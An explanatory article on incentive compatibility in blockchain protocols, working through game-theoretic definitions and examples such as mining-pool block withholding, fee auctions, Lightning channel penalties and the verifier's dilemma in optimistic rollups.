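# Incentive compatibility in blockchain protocols: what it guarantees and what it leaves out

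## Blockchain protocols as games

A blockchain protocol is a set of rules by which computers belonging to strangers keep a shared record of who owns which coins. Researchers call such a protocol incentive-compatible when participants who want as many coins as possible do best by following its rules. This gives participants a reason to follow the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a protocol that destroys half of everyone's funds, which rational participants might still follow.

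### A record whose order decides who owns what

Suppose Ann owns one coin and signs two payments, one giving the coin to Ben and the other giving the same coin to Cleo. Both signatures are genuine, so ownership depends on which payment came first, because the earlier one counts and the later one is void. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008), the pseudonymous paper that started the field, calls this the double-spending problem. A bank solves it by keeping the books itself. Nakamoto proposed doing without the bank by having users announce every transaction publicly and having the participants agree on a single history of the order in which the transactions arrived.

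A blockchain is that history. Participants gather transactions into batches called blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the previous block. Avarikioti and colleagues model this with one function per participant. Let Ω be the set of all possible orderings of transactions. For each participant i, the function ωᵢ: Ω → ℝ takes an ordering and returns i's balance. In Ann's case, an ordering with Ben's payment first gives Ben one coin and Cleo none, and the opposite ordering swaps their balances. The ordering alone determines the balances, so anyone who can influence the ordering can influence the balances.

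In Bitcoin those people are the miners. A miner's machine feeds one input after another into a hash function until the result falls below a target, a method called proof of work. Whoever succeeds first may add the next block. The software resets the target every 2,016 blocks to keep new blocks appearing about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. The successful miner collects newly created coins plus the fees that users attached to their transactions. The number of new coins halves about every four years. It was 12.5 per block in 2017, when Sompolinsky and Zohar described the system in *Bitcoin's Underlying Incentives*, and is 3.125 now. If two miners extend the chain at nearly the same moment, the others settle on whichever branch accumulates more computing work, and the miner of the abandoned block gets nothing.

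Ethereum, another large blockchain, worked in a similar way until September 2022, when it switched to "proof of stake". Its block producers are now validators, who qualify by locking up coins in a smart contract. A smart contract is a program that the computers in the network run and that can hold coins and pay them out only on conditions written in its code. According to Ethereum's *Frequently Asked Questions*, running a validator requires a deposit of 32 ether, Ethereum's own coin. If a validator provably contradicts itself, for instance by proposing two blocks for the same turn, the network destroys part of the deposit and ejects the validator. This penalty is called slashing.

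### Why nobody can impose the rules

A company that copies its database onto twenty of its own servers decides what software those servers run. Blockchain designers give up this control on purpose. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) describes the resulting difficulties: nobody knows beforehand who will take part or how many they will be, participants start and stop whenever they like, and one participant can use any number of identities. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) describes free entry and exit as a typical goal of blockchain protocols. Nakamoto's e-mail announcing Bitcoin, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), listed "Participants can be anonymous" among the system's main properties.

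Because participants can join under any name, there is usually nobody to sue, and an expelled participant can return under a new identity. For the same reason, protocols allocate influence by computing power or locked coins. A miner who splits the same machines among a thousand identities produces as many blocks as before.

Participants run the software on their own machines and can change it. Sompolinsky and Zohar summarise the behaviour Bitcoin prescribes in four rules: participants should check every message they receive, pass on the valid ones, publish their own blocks immediately, and build on the longest chain they know of. Other participants can enforce some of these rules. They ignore a block that contains an invalid payment, so its miner loses the reward. But nobody can see whether a miner passed on a transaction with a high fee or withheld it in the hope of being the only one able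 to collect the fee. Similarly, a block that arrives late may have been delayed by a slow connection or withheld by its miner.

Miners can have a reason to ignore even the instruction to check messages. Checking a new block takes time, during which an expensive machine stands idle, so some miners used to start building on blocks they had not yet checked. In July 2015, a bug led someone to produce an invalid block, and miners who had not checked it added five more before the rest of the network rejected all six.

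*PREStO* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras, 2019) concludes that nobody can enforce intended behaviour in a decentralised system, so one of the protocol's core tasks is to give people an incentive to behave as intended. Judging whether a protocol succeeds requires a way to describe what each participant can do and what they get out of it.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by three ingredients: two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each. In a blockchain protocol, the players are the participants. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that can arise. A miner's strategy includes what to do on finding a block, on hearing of somebody else's block, and on seeing two branches of equal length. A payoff is a number that the player wants to maximise.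 For blockchains, it is usually the number of coins the player holds at the end, and a participant with this payoff is called a coin maximiser.

In a game-theoretic model, following the protocol is one of the strategies each player is free to choose. Leonardos and colleagues call this strategy d, for "default", and treat every other strategy as a deviation, including elaborate fraud and switching the machine off.

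What will the players choose? The most widely used answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, give the formal condition. Let σ be the whole set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ the payoff of i. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

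uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

The left side is what i gets by switching to τᵢ while all the others keep their strategies. The sign is "at most", so the strategies can still be an equilibrium if a player would do equally well by switching. The condition covers only one player switching at a time, not two players switching together.

A dominant strategy meets the stricter test of being best for a player whatever the others do, so the player need not predict their choices. If every player has a dominant strategy and plays it, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but many equilibria involve no dominant strategies. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, for example, but driving on the right is not a dominant strategy because a driver does better on the left when everyone else drives there.

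Block withholding, a kind of sabotage in Bitcoin mining pools, shows how to apply both tests. A small miner rarely finds a block. In 2017 a single machine had less than one chance in 600,000 of producing the next one, an average wait of more than eleven years. Miners therefore join pools and share the income. The pool's manager estimates each member's work from the near misses it sends in, which are inputs that almost solve the puzzle and turn up far more often than full solutions. A member can withhold blocks by sending in near misses and secretly discarding any full solution, and still draw a share of income to which it contributes nothing.

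A lone miner who joins a pool and withholds the blocks they find loses money, but *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) shows that a whole pool can gain by sending some of its machines to do this in a rival pool. This is because the supply of new coins is fixed. If a pool has a fifth of all computing power, about a fifth of the coins won by an additional honest machine would otherwise have gone to the pool's other machines. The machine therefore adds only about four fifths of an ordinary share to the pool's income. The same machine placed in the rival pool collects close to a full share there.

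Now suppose there are two such pools, A and B, each with a fifth of the computing power, while everyone else mines independently and honestly. Eyal's formulas give the following incomes for every 1,000 coins the system pays out, rounded to whole coins, with A's income first in each cell and B's second. A pool that "complies" sends no saboteurs, and one that "attacks" sends the most profitable number, about 12 per cent of its machines.

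| | B complies | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 200, 200 | 183, 202 |
| **A attacks** | 202, 183 | 186, 186 |

A cell is a Nash equilibrium if neither pool can raise its income by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. The top left cell, where both comply, fails because A can raise its income from 200 to 202 coins by attacking. The bottom left, where A attacks and B complies, fails because B can raise its income from 183 to 186 by attacking too. The top right fails for the same reason, with the pools reversed. The bottom right, where both attack, is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, because a pool that stops attacking on its own falls from 186 to 183.

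Attacking is also the dominant strategy for both pools. If B complies, A earns 202 coins by attacking and 200 by complying. If B attacks, A earns 186 by attacking and 183 by complying. The same holds for B. Yet, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each pool ends up worse off when both attack than when both comply, here by 14 coins, which go to the miners outside the two pools.

The table describes a single decision, but real pools face it every day. Eyal points out that a pool can notice when it is under attack and retaliate, which makes a lasting truce possible. He takes the rarity of reported attacks as a sign that the pools had reached one, perhaps tacitly. Such a truce is fragile because a pool can tell that somebody is withholding but may be unable to tell who.

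A designer who dislikes a game's outcome can change the payoffs while leaving the available strategies the same. *Discouraging Pool Block Withholding Attacks in Bitcoins* (2020) analyzes pools whose managers keep a fraction of the rewards and share out the rest, which makes infiltration less profitable. For most reasonable fractions, mutual compliance then becomes a Nash equilibrium with any number of pools, and it is the only one when there are two pools.

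Each step of the cell-by-cell check compares two payoffs of the same player, so the result depends on the differences between payoffs and not on their overall level. Taking 100 coins away from every entry in the table leaves the equilibrium and the dominant strategy unchanged, though everyone is much poorer. Abraham and colleagues make the general point that "there is no reason for an equilibrium to be a good outcome". Leonardos and colleagues classify protocols under separate headings for the quality of what a protocol delivers and the stability of the behaviour it prescribes.

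### Two ways to think about misbehaviour

Long before Bitcoin, cryptographers and designers of distributed systems analyzed unreliable participants without using payoffs. They divide participants into the honest, who follow the protocol, and the "Byzantine", who may do anything, including crash, lie, or coordinate for no discernible reason. A security proof then shows that the system works as long as the Byzantine share stays below some bound. For open blockchains, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden give a bound of one half of the computing power or locked coins if messages arrive within a known time. If delays can be long and unpredictable, the bound drops to one third and holds only if the honest participants stay online.

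Nakamoto's paper contains a calculation in this style. Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p the honest share, with p larger than q. The probability that an attacker z blocks behind the honest chain ever catches up is (q/p)ᶻ, which shrinks quickly as z grows. To keep the risk of a reversal under 0.1 per cent, someone accepting a payment should wait for 5 further blocks if the attacker has 10 per cent of the power, 24 if it has 30 per cent, and 340 if it has 45 per cent. The calculation takes q as given and does not explain why those who hold the rest of the power would keep to the rules.

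Game theory assumes that every player pursues a payoff. It has, as Abraham and colleagues put it, no good guys and no bad guys, so the analyst has to explain why players would follow the protocol, and that requires knowing their payoffs. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of work that combines game theory and cryptography, observe that a cryptographer usually leaves open how much an adversary values success, because the system should withstand any adversary, though perhaps only one with limited computing power. The game theorist's player puts a definite value on each outcome and typically has no such limit. A vandal who will pay to see the system fail fits easily into the cryptographer's model but badly into a game where players maximise coins. An ordinary miner who would deviate for two extra coins is harder for the cryptographer to model, because the miner must be either counted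 as Byzantine or trusted to be honest.

Nakamoto assumed an honest majority, but also argued briefly that even a greedy attacker with most of the computing power "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because the rules would give the attacker most of the new coins, while fraud would undermine the value of the coins the attacker already held. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) separate two questions. The first is how large a share of the computing power or coins an attacker can hold before the protocol's guarantees fail, which research over the past decade has answered for a range of settings. The second is how likely someone is to acquire more than that share and use it to attack. They argue that the second question makes no sense without specifying what an attack costs the attacker.

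## What it means for a protocol to be incentive-compatible

To turn the equilibrium test into a definition of incentive compatibility, a researcher has to specify the payoff, which deviations count and how blocks are produced. Avarikioti and colleagues define the payoff as the number of coins a participant can expect to hold at the end. They count joint deviations as well as individual ones, and they define incentive compatibility relative to a stated model of block production. Their definition covers applications that run on a blockchain, such as a contract through which two people exchange payments.

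### The definition, symbol by symbol

Let N be the set of people using the application and M the set of miners or validators. Let σ* be the prescribed behaviour, meaning the set of strategies in which everyone complies. The application is incentive-compatible if

uᵢ(σ*) ≥ uᵢ(σ)

for every participant i in N or M and every σ that differs from σ* only in what i does. The inequality must also survive any merger of participants into a coalition that acts as one player.

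The term uᵢ(σ) is i's payoff. Strategies alone don't settle the outcome, because chance decides who produces the next block. Each σ therefore gives every possible ordering b of the transactions some probability P_σ(b), and the function ωᵢ turns an ordering into i's balance. The payoff is the average balance, weighted by those probabilities:

uᵢ(σ) = Σ_b P_σ(b) · ωᵢ(b).

If complying gives Ben 10 coins nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, his average payoff from complying is 9 coins. A deviation that gives him 8 coins for certain therefore doesn't violate the inequality. A cautious person might well take the 8, but in the model, Ben cares only about the average.

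A function η (eta) describes mergers by mapping each participant to whoever decides on their behalf. If η maps Cleo to Ben, Ben chooses both strategies and his payoff is the sum of their balances. If η maps everyone to themselves, only the ordinary Nash condition remains. A coalition may include at most one miner, so to study a cartel of miners, the analyst models it as a single miner with their combined computing power.

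Avarikioti and colleagues write β for the model of block production. In one such model, miners choose which transactions to include in their blocks, but they always extend the same chain and never withhold a finished block. A proof in that model can show that bribing miners to leave out a payment is unprofitable, but it doesn't cover what happens if miners withhold blocks. The definition also assumes that the miners' own game has exactly one equilibrium for each set of transactions, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. With two equilibria, uᵢ could take two values, and the inequality might hold for one and fail for the other.

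This test removes weakly dominated strategies before checking the inequality. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose Ben and Cleo each lock 5 coins in an account that opens only if both sign, and that then pays each of them 5. Suppose also that the protocol tells them not to sign. If either refuses, the other gets nothing whether they sign or not, so mutual refusal is a Nash equilibrium. But signing costs nothing and brings 5 coins if the other person also signs, so refusal is weakly dominated. Removing it removes the behaviour the protocol prescribes, so the protocol fails this test despite being a Nash equilibrium. It also fails the coalition condition, because Ben and Cleo can raise their joint balance from 0 to 10 by signing together.

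When participants have finitely many strategies, deleting weakly dominated ones can only make the test harder to pass, because for every profitable deviation that is deleted, another remains that is at least as profitable.

### What the inequality leaves out

Both sides of the inequality are balances of the same participant or coalition, one from complying and one from deviating. It contains no term for the total number of coins, how evenly people hold them, how long a payment takes, or what anyone owned before joining. (Economists handle the last of these with a separate requirement, the participation constraint.)

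The coalition condition partly accounts for users' total payoff. If all the users of an application could do better by deviating together, they would do so and the protocol would fail the condition, as the joint account does. But the condition only rules out losses that participants can avoid. If the code destroys half of everyone's coins whatever anybody does, no deviation prevents the loss, and the protocol can pass even against a coalition of all its users.

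### Weaker and stronger versions

Other researchers use the same name for different conditions. Leonardos and colleagues define incentive compatibility as the plain Nash inequality, with no coalitions and no deletions. *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (2026) defines mining as incentive-compatible at a share c if the prescribed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium whenever no miner has more than c of the computing power. The aim is to find the largest such share.

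| Version | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nobody gains by deviating alone while all the others comply | Joint deviations, and what to do once somebody else has deviated |
| Bayesian Nash | Nobody gains on average, given what they believe about the others' private information | Deviations by someone who learns that information first |
| Dominant strategy | Complying is best for each participant whatever the others do | Joint deviations |
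| Coalition-proof | No coalition up to a stated size raises its joint payoff while everyone outside it complies | Larger coalitions, and what to do once outsiders deviate |
| Approximate | No deviation gains more than a small amount ε | Deviations that gain ε or less |

A protocol that passes either the dominant-strategy test or the coalition-proof test also passes the Nash test, and one that passes the Nash test passes the approximate test for every ε. A protocol can pass the dominant-strategy test and still fail the coalition-proof one, as some auctions do.

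Ann, Ben and Cleo want the one free place in a block, which is worth 10 coins to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the place is worth to them, Ann wins, pays 7 and is 3 coins better off. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, and someone else's bid sets the price. Ben can beat Ann by bidding 11, but he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. But if Ann and Ben cooperate, Ben can bid nothing, so that Ann pays Cleo's 4 instead of 7 and the two have 3 extra coins to share. The auction is therefore incentive-compatible for bidders acting alone, but not for two who collude.

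Researchers who study fee auctions specify which parties a result protects against. *Bandwidth Fee Mechanisms for Certified Transaction Dissemination* (2026) gives separate names to protection against a single user, against up to c validators, and against up to c validators plus up to d users. A fee auction cannot always have every desirable property at once. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) reports that earlier work implies a fee auction with limited space can resist both single users and coalitions that include two or more users only if no user or miner expects to gain anything from taking part honestly.

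None of the five versions prevents a losing bidder from raising the winner's price in the same auction. If Ben raises his bid from 7 to 9, he still loses and pays nothing, but Ann now pays 9. The inequality allows ties, so Ben's higher bid doesn't violate it, however much it costs Ann. Zhang and colleagues propose a further property, rational-harm proofness, under which nobody can hurt an honest participant without also hurting themselves. Neither this property nor incentive compatibility implies the other. For example, in an auction where winners pay their own bids, honest winners gain nothing, so nobody can make them worse off, but each would do better by bidding less.

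Deleting weakly dominated strategies would remove Ben's inflated bid from the analysis, because it could backfire if Ann bid 8. That possibility is a poor reason to ignore the inflated bid when Ben can see Ann's bid before he makes his own, as he can on many blockchains, where transactions wait in public until a miner includes them in a block.

The Bayesian version also depends on what a participant can see beforehand. The economist Roger Myerson gives an example in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and each thinks the other's two values are equally likely. They report their values privately to a mediator. If the reports are $0 and $100, they trade at $50. If only one of them reports being eager to trade (the seller at $0 or the buyer at $100), they trade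 with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager one a gain of $20. If neither does, they don't trade.

Take a seller whose true value is $0. If he reports it honestly, he expects ½ · 5/6 · 20 + ½ · 50, about $33.33. If he claims $80, he expects ½ · 5/6 · 80, also about $33.33, so lying gains him nothing. But if he hears the buyer report $100 before he speaks, he expects $50 from honesty and 5/6 · 80, about $66.67, from lying. The mechanism is then no longer incentive-compatible, even though its rules haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues use conditions that must hold even for participants who act after seeing all the honest bids.

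Coalition-proofness depends on whether the members of a coalition can make binding promises to one another. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) studies a network of storage providers who audit each other and report the results. Members of a coalition would like to skip the audits and report good scores for one another. If they cannot bind themselves to this deal, honest behaviour is the only equilibrium that resists coalitions of fewer than half the providers. If they can, the protocol needs an extra safeguard that exposes false reports to slashing. Avarikioti and colleagues assume that members can bind themselves, because they treat a coalition as a single person.

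The approximate version exists mostly because network delays make exact equality too strict a requirement. Kiayias and Stouka (2020), in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, allow a coalition that would earn U by complying to earn at most U + ε|U| + ε′ by deviating, where ε is a proportional slack and ε′ a fixed one. They require this to hold in all but a negligible fraction of runs, while most definitions require it only on average. For miners who maximise coins and a puzzle of fixed difficulty, they prove that Bitcoin meets the condition against a coalition of all participants but one. The slack ε can be any number slightly above s, the expected number of blocks found in the time a message needs to reach everyone. If s is 0.002, deviating can add little more than 0.2 per cent to the coalition's income. Whether a miner would rewrite their software for that depends on how large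 the income is, which the definition does not take into account.

*Slow and Steady* (2026) uses a narrower notion, called compliance, that concerns one named kind of misbehaviour. A protocol is compliant with respect to abstaining, for example, if nobody gains by abstaining when everyone else follows the rules, even if some other deviation pays handsomely. (In the rest of this discussion, "complying" keeps its ordinary meaning of doing what the protocol prescribes.)

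### Where the term comes from

The term "incentive-compatible" comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules would lead self-interested people to a desired result. Its founder, Leonid Hurwicz, was responding to a 1930s dispute over whether central planning could do as well as markets. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize with Hurwicz, recalls in his lecture *Mechanism Design* (2007) that the dispute frustrated onlookers because the participants left words like "decentralization" undefined. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added the concept of incentive compatibility.

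*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), by the prize committee of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains that a mechanism is incentive-compatible in Hurwicz's sense if reporting one's private information truthfully is a dominant strategy. The designer starts from a goal, such as a seller's profit or the welfare of everyone involved, and looks for the mechanism that best serves it, with incentive compatibility as a constraint.

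Requiring incentive compatibility can mean giving up other goals. Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy no incentive-compatible mechanism can both leave everyone at least as well off as staying out and produce an outcome that can't be improved for one person without hurting another. Around the same time, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found mechanisms for shared projects in which honesty is a dominant strategy and a project is built exactly when it is worth its cost, but the payments generally don't add up to that cost. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to three villagers. In the simplest version, each pays the cost minus what the other two say the bridge is worth to them, so they pay 30, 20 and 10. The total is 60, which is 40 less than the bridge costs.

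Maskin's lecture has an example that shows the goal coming first. An energy authority must choose one fuel for Alice and Bob, and wants one that each of them ranks first or second. If they care mostly about the present, Alice's order is gas, oil, coal, nuclear and Bob's is nuclear, oil, coal, gas, so the right choice is oil. If they care mostly about the future, their rankings change and the right choice is gas. Alice and Bob know which case holds, and the authority doesn't. Asking them is useless, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each gives the same answer regardless of the truth. Instead the authority lets Alice pick a row and Bob a column:

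| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

When the present matters most, Bob does better choosing left whichever row Alice picks, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then picks top because she prefers oil to nuclear, and the authority gets the oil it wanted. When the future matters most, the same reasoning leads to gas. Top is Alice's best reply to left, but it isn't a dominant strategy, because if Bob chose right, she would choose bottom to get gas. So the scheme works in Nash equilibrium, but a designer who insisted on dominant strategies would have to reject it.

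In *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) make reaching a desirable outcome part of what incentive compatibility means. They define a social choice rule as a rule that picks the desirable outcomes for each possible set of preferences, and they describe the "problem of incentive compatibility" as finding a game whose equilibria all lead to outcomes the rule would pick.

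Myerson's definition is broader in one respect. He imagines a trustworthy mediator who collects everyone's private information and then recommends an action to each person. The mediator's plan is incentive-compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and follow the recommendations. By the revelation principle, any outcome that people can achieve in equilibrium under any rules can also be achieved under such a plan.

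### The dispute in Ethereum research

*Honest Bids ≠ Incentive Compatibility*, a 2025 post by a mechanism design researcher on Ethereum's research forum, argues that many papers connected to the Ethereum Foundation and similar institutions prove that users will bid honestly and call the protocol incentive-compatible without saying which outcome the honest bids are supposed to bring about. The post attributes part of the confusion to the Vickrey auction, where honest bidding does achieve a recognised goal, giving each place to whoever values it most.

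Honest bidding can easily fail to produce an efficient result. If block producers have private costs, efficiency also depends on those costs, which users' honest bids don't reveal. If what a user will pay depends on the total fees others are paying, even the standard Vickrey auction no longer guarantees an efficient allocation. The post adds that a bid is not the same as a private preference. A mechanism must draw out whatever private information affects people's behaviour, and a single number may not contain it.

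The post drew little discussion, though one reply welcomed it and asked for more criticism of this kind. The post criticizes the literature in general without examining any one paper in detail, which makes it hard to judge how common the fault is or how much damage it has done.

The looser usage has precedent in economics. Ledyard (1989), in *Incentive Compatibility*, describes Hurwicz's concept as covering mechanisms whose participants "would not find it advantageous to violate the rules of the process". Blockchain researchers mean nearly the same thing. Myerson's "obedience" also fits a miner better than truthful reporting does. When a protocol tells miners to publish their blocks at once, they have no private preference to reveal, and the designer worries about a hidden action. Some blockchain researchers are also explicit about what the term leaves out. Avarikioti and colleagues, for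 example, state that their property doesn't assess a protocol's quality.

Stating the intended outcome separately from the prescribed behaviour matters most for auctions, where honest bids are only a means to the allocation. It matters less for mining, where the prescribed behaviour, everyone extending one chain, is already close to the goal, but it still helps. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, 2026) starts from the outcome Nakamoto wanted, a single longest chain in which each miner's long-run share of the blocks equals their share of the computing power. Nakamoto's own rules are known not to form an equilibrium, so the paper proposes other rules, called inertial mining, that lead to the same outcome and are an equilibrium as long as every miner has less than half the computing power. Inertial mining is indistinguishable from Bitcoin's current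 rules while everyone complies, and differs only in how miners respond once somebody deviates.

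## How deposits and penalties make deviation unprofitable

Inertial mining relies on other miners to respond to a deviation. Many protocols, including Ethereum, instead rely on slashing. A participant first locks a deposit of D coins, and the protocol defines an offence that leaves evidence a program can check. If somebody submits the evidence in time, the program confiscates the deposit.

Suppose the deviation brings in G coins and someone proves it with probability p. The participant then expects G − pD from deviating and nothing extra from complying, so a coin maximiser complies if

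pD > G.

The gain G depends on how much value the participant can redirect, and it often grows as more people use the protocol. The probability of punishment p depends on whether anyone is watching, whether the offence leaves proof, and whether that proof reaches a block before the deadline (an offender may try to bribe miners to keep it out). The designer sets the deposit D, limited by how much participants are willing to lock up. If only half of all offences are punished, the deposit must be more than twice the gain.

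This condition assumes that offenders keep the G coins even when someone catches them. In many protocols the proof also cancels the gain. An offender then gains G with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so complying is better if pD > (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p > G / (G + D).

If a detected deviator loses the gain as well as the deposit, a deposit smaller than the gain can be enough to deter deviation, provided detection is likely. With a gain of 90 coins and a deposit of 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 90 per cent.

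### Cheating in a payment channel

The Lightning Network, a payment system built on top of Bitcoin, uses this kind of penalty. Suppose Alice and Bob lock 10 coins at a Bitcoin address that releases them only with both signatures. They can then pay each other off the blockchain by signing a new division of the coins each time. This arrangement is a payment channel, and each division is a state of the channel. Both hold every state as a signed transaction ready to publish, so either can close the channel alone by publishing the latest one.

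Alice and Bob have 10 coins in a Lightning channel. Alice's latest balance is 3 coins, but she still has an old state that gives her 8 and is tempted to publish it. *Model Checking the Security of the Lightning Network* (2025) explains that nobody can undo a signature on an old state, so Lightning relies on punishment. Whenever Alice and Bob agree on a new state, each gives the other a secret key that revokes the previous one. If Alice publishes a revoked state, a timelock (a condition that makes a transaction valid only after a set time or block) temporarily stops her from spending her 8 coins. During that time Bob can use the key to take them, which leaves him with all 10.

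If Bob catches Alice with probability p, she expects 8(1 − p) coins if she cheats and has 3 for certain if she complies. Cheating is profitable only if 8(1 − p) > 3, or p < 5/8. The formula above gives the same threshold, since she stands to gain 5 coins and lose 3.

The penalty does not deter Alice if her latest balance is 0. She then expects 8(1 − p) coins from cheating and nothing from complying, so cheating pays if there is any chance that Bob will miss it. A required reserve, a minimum balance that neither party may spend, gives her something to lose. With a reserve of 0.1 coins, cheating pays only if 8(1 − p) > 0.1, so Bob deters her if he misses fewer than one revoked state in 80. A reserve of 1 coin would deter her even if he missed almost one in eight, but it would lock up ten times as many of her coins.

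Bob must also have an incentive to punish Alice. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) includes the transaction fee that he pays to claim her coins. In its example, the fee is 2 coins, Alice's latest balance is 1, and she publishes an old state that gives her 1.8. If Bob does nothing, he ends up 0.8 coins worse off than if she had been honest. If he punishes her, he collects her 1.8 coins but pays 2, so his loss grows to 1 coin. He therefore does better to let her cheat. Rain and colleagues conclude that a rational party should never let the other's balance fall below the fee.

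This makes it hard to choose a reserve, because fees vary so much that a reserve that is ample in one year may be too small in another. Kumar's *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?* (2026) traced every one-sided closure on the Bitcoin blockchain since 2018. For publicly announced channels, the median cost in fees was 14,318 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) in 2020 and 925 in 2026.

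The length of the timelock affects p, since Bob has to be online, or pay someone to watch for him, before it runs out. A longer timelock gives him more time but makes honest people wait longer for their money. Kumar found that about half of the timelocks last 144 blocks, roughly a day, and a tenth last about two weeks.

From 2018 to October 2026, Kumar counted 950 penalty transactions, which took 11.4 bitcoins, against 523,815 one-sided closures. These figures don't prove that the threat of a penalty prevents cheating, because a closure that uses a revoked state and goes unpunished looks exactly like an ordinary one.

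A penalty also doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat. In one week in September and October 2026, 306 channels incurred penalties. All but one of these cases match a bug in Core Lightning, a program for running channels, that made it publish outdated states. A fix was already available, but users whose software still had the bug faced the same penalty as deliberate cheaters.

Accidental penalties are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If a compliant participant loses the deposit by mistake with probability q, complying costs qD on average, and the first condition becomes (p − q)D > G. A larger deposit also makes each accident more expensive, which matters to anyone deciding whether to join.

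### Who pays for the checking?

Bob has a reason to watch the channel because the coins at risk are his. Other protocols rely on watchers with much less at stake. A rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain such as Ethereum and posts a short claim there about the resulting balances. An optimistic rollup accepts each claim unless someone proves it false during a challenge period, which typically lasts seven days according to Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)*. The proposer who posts the claim puts up a deposit, and a successful challenger receives part of it.

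One honest challenger is enough to stop a theft, but that challenger has to reprocess every transaction to check a claim. In *Games in Public Announcement*, Liu and Zeng describe the usual reward scheme, which pays challengers for exposing invalid claims but not for confirming valid ones. Checking therefore loses money if proposers never cheat, yet if nobody checks, a proposer can take everything in the rollup. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

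Li's *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms* reduces the problem to a game between one proposer and one challenger. Suppose a false claim earns the proposer 50 coins, which it keeps even if the challenger exposes the claim, and the penalty for being exposed is 100 coins. Checking costs the challenger 1 coin, and exposing a false claim earns it 80. The proposer's payoff comes first in each cell.

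| | Challenger checks | Challenger doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer posts a false claim** | −50, 79 | 50, 0 |
| **Proposer posts a true claim** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is a Nash equilibrium. If the claim is true, the challenger saves a coin by not checking. If the challenger doesn't check, the proposer gains 50 by lying. If the proposer lies, the challenger gains 79 by checking. If the challenger checks, the proposer does better by telling the truth.

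In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The proposer lies with a probability equal to the checking cost divided by the reward, because the average reward from checking then equals its cost. In the example, where checking costs 1 coin, the proposer lies once in 80 claims. The challenger checks with probability G/D, which is one half in the example, because pD then equals G. About 0.6 per cent of claims in the example are therefore both false and unchecked.

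Raising the penalty alone doesn't reduce lying here, because the challenger responds by checking less often. If the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000 coins while the reward stays at 80, the proposer still lies once in 80 claims, but the challenger checks only 5 per cent of claims. The share of claims that are both false and unchecked nearly doubles, to about 1.2 per cent. If the reward also rises tenfold, to 800, the proposer lies less often and that share falls to about 0.12 per cent.

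Li's model implies that optimistic protocols cannot be perfectly secure if everyone is rational, but the remaining risk may be tiny. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes a similar game in which exposure also cancels the proposer's gain, and a checker who misses a theft loses a deposit too. In its example, a rollup holds $1 billion, the proposer deposits $1 million, the checker deposits $100,000 and checking a claim costs $1. In equilibrium, the checker checks 99.9 per cent of claims, the proposer lies about once in 1.1 million, and a false claim gets through about once in a billion. The average loss is about 91 cents per claim, less than the cost of checking one.

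These odds depend on the checker continuing to pay $1 per claim for a reward that comes once in a million claims, and on the checker estimating that chance correctly. A small error in the estimate is enough to make never checking look like the better choice.

Adding checkers makes things slightly worse in this model, because they expect to share the reward and each relies partly on the others. With 12 checkers, each checks only about 44 per cent of claims. The probability that at least one checks stays at 99.9 per cent, but the proposer lies nearly six times as often. Mamageishvili and Felten still see a case for having more than one checker, since a lone checker may go offline.

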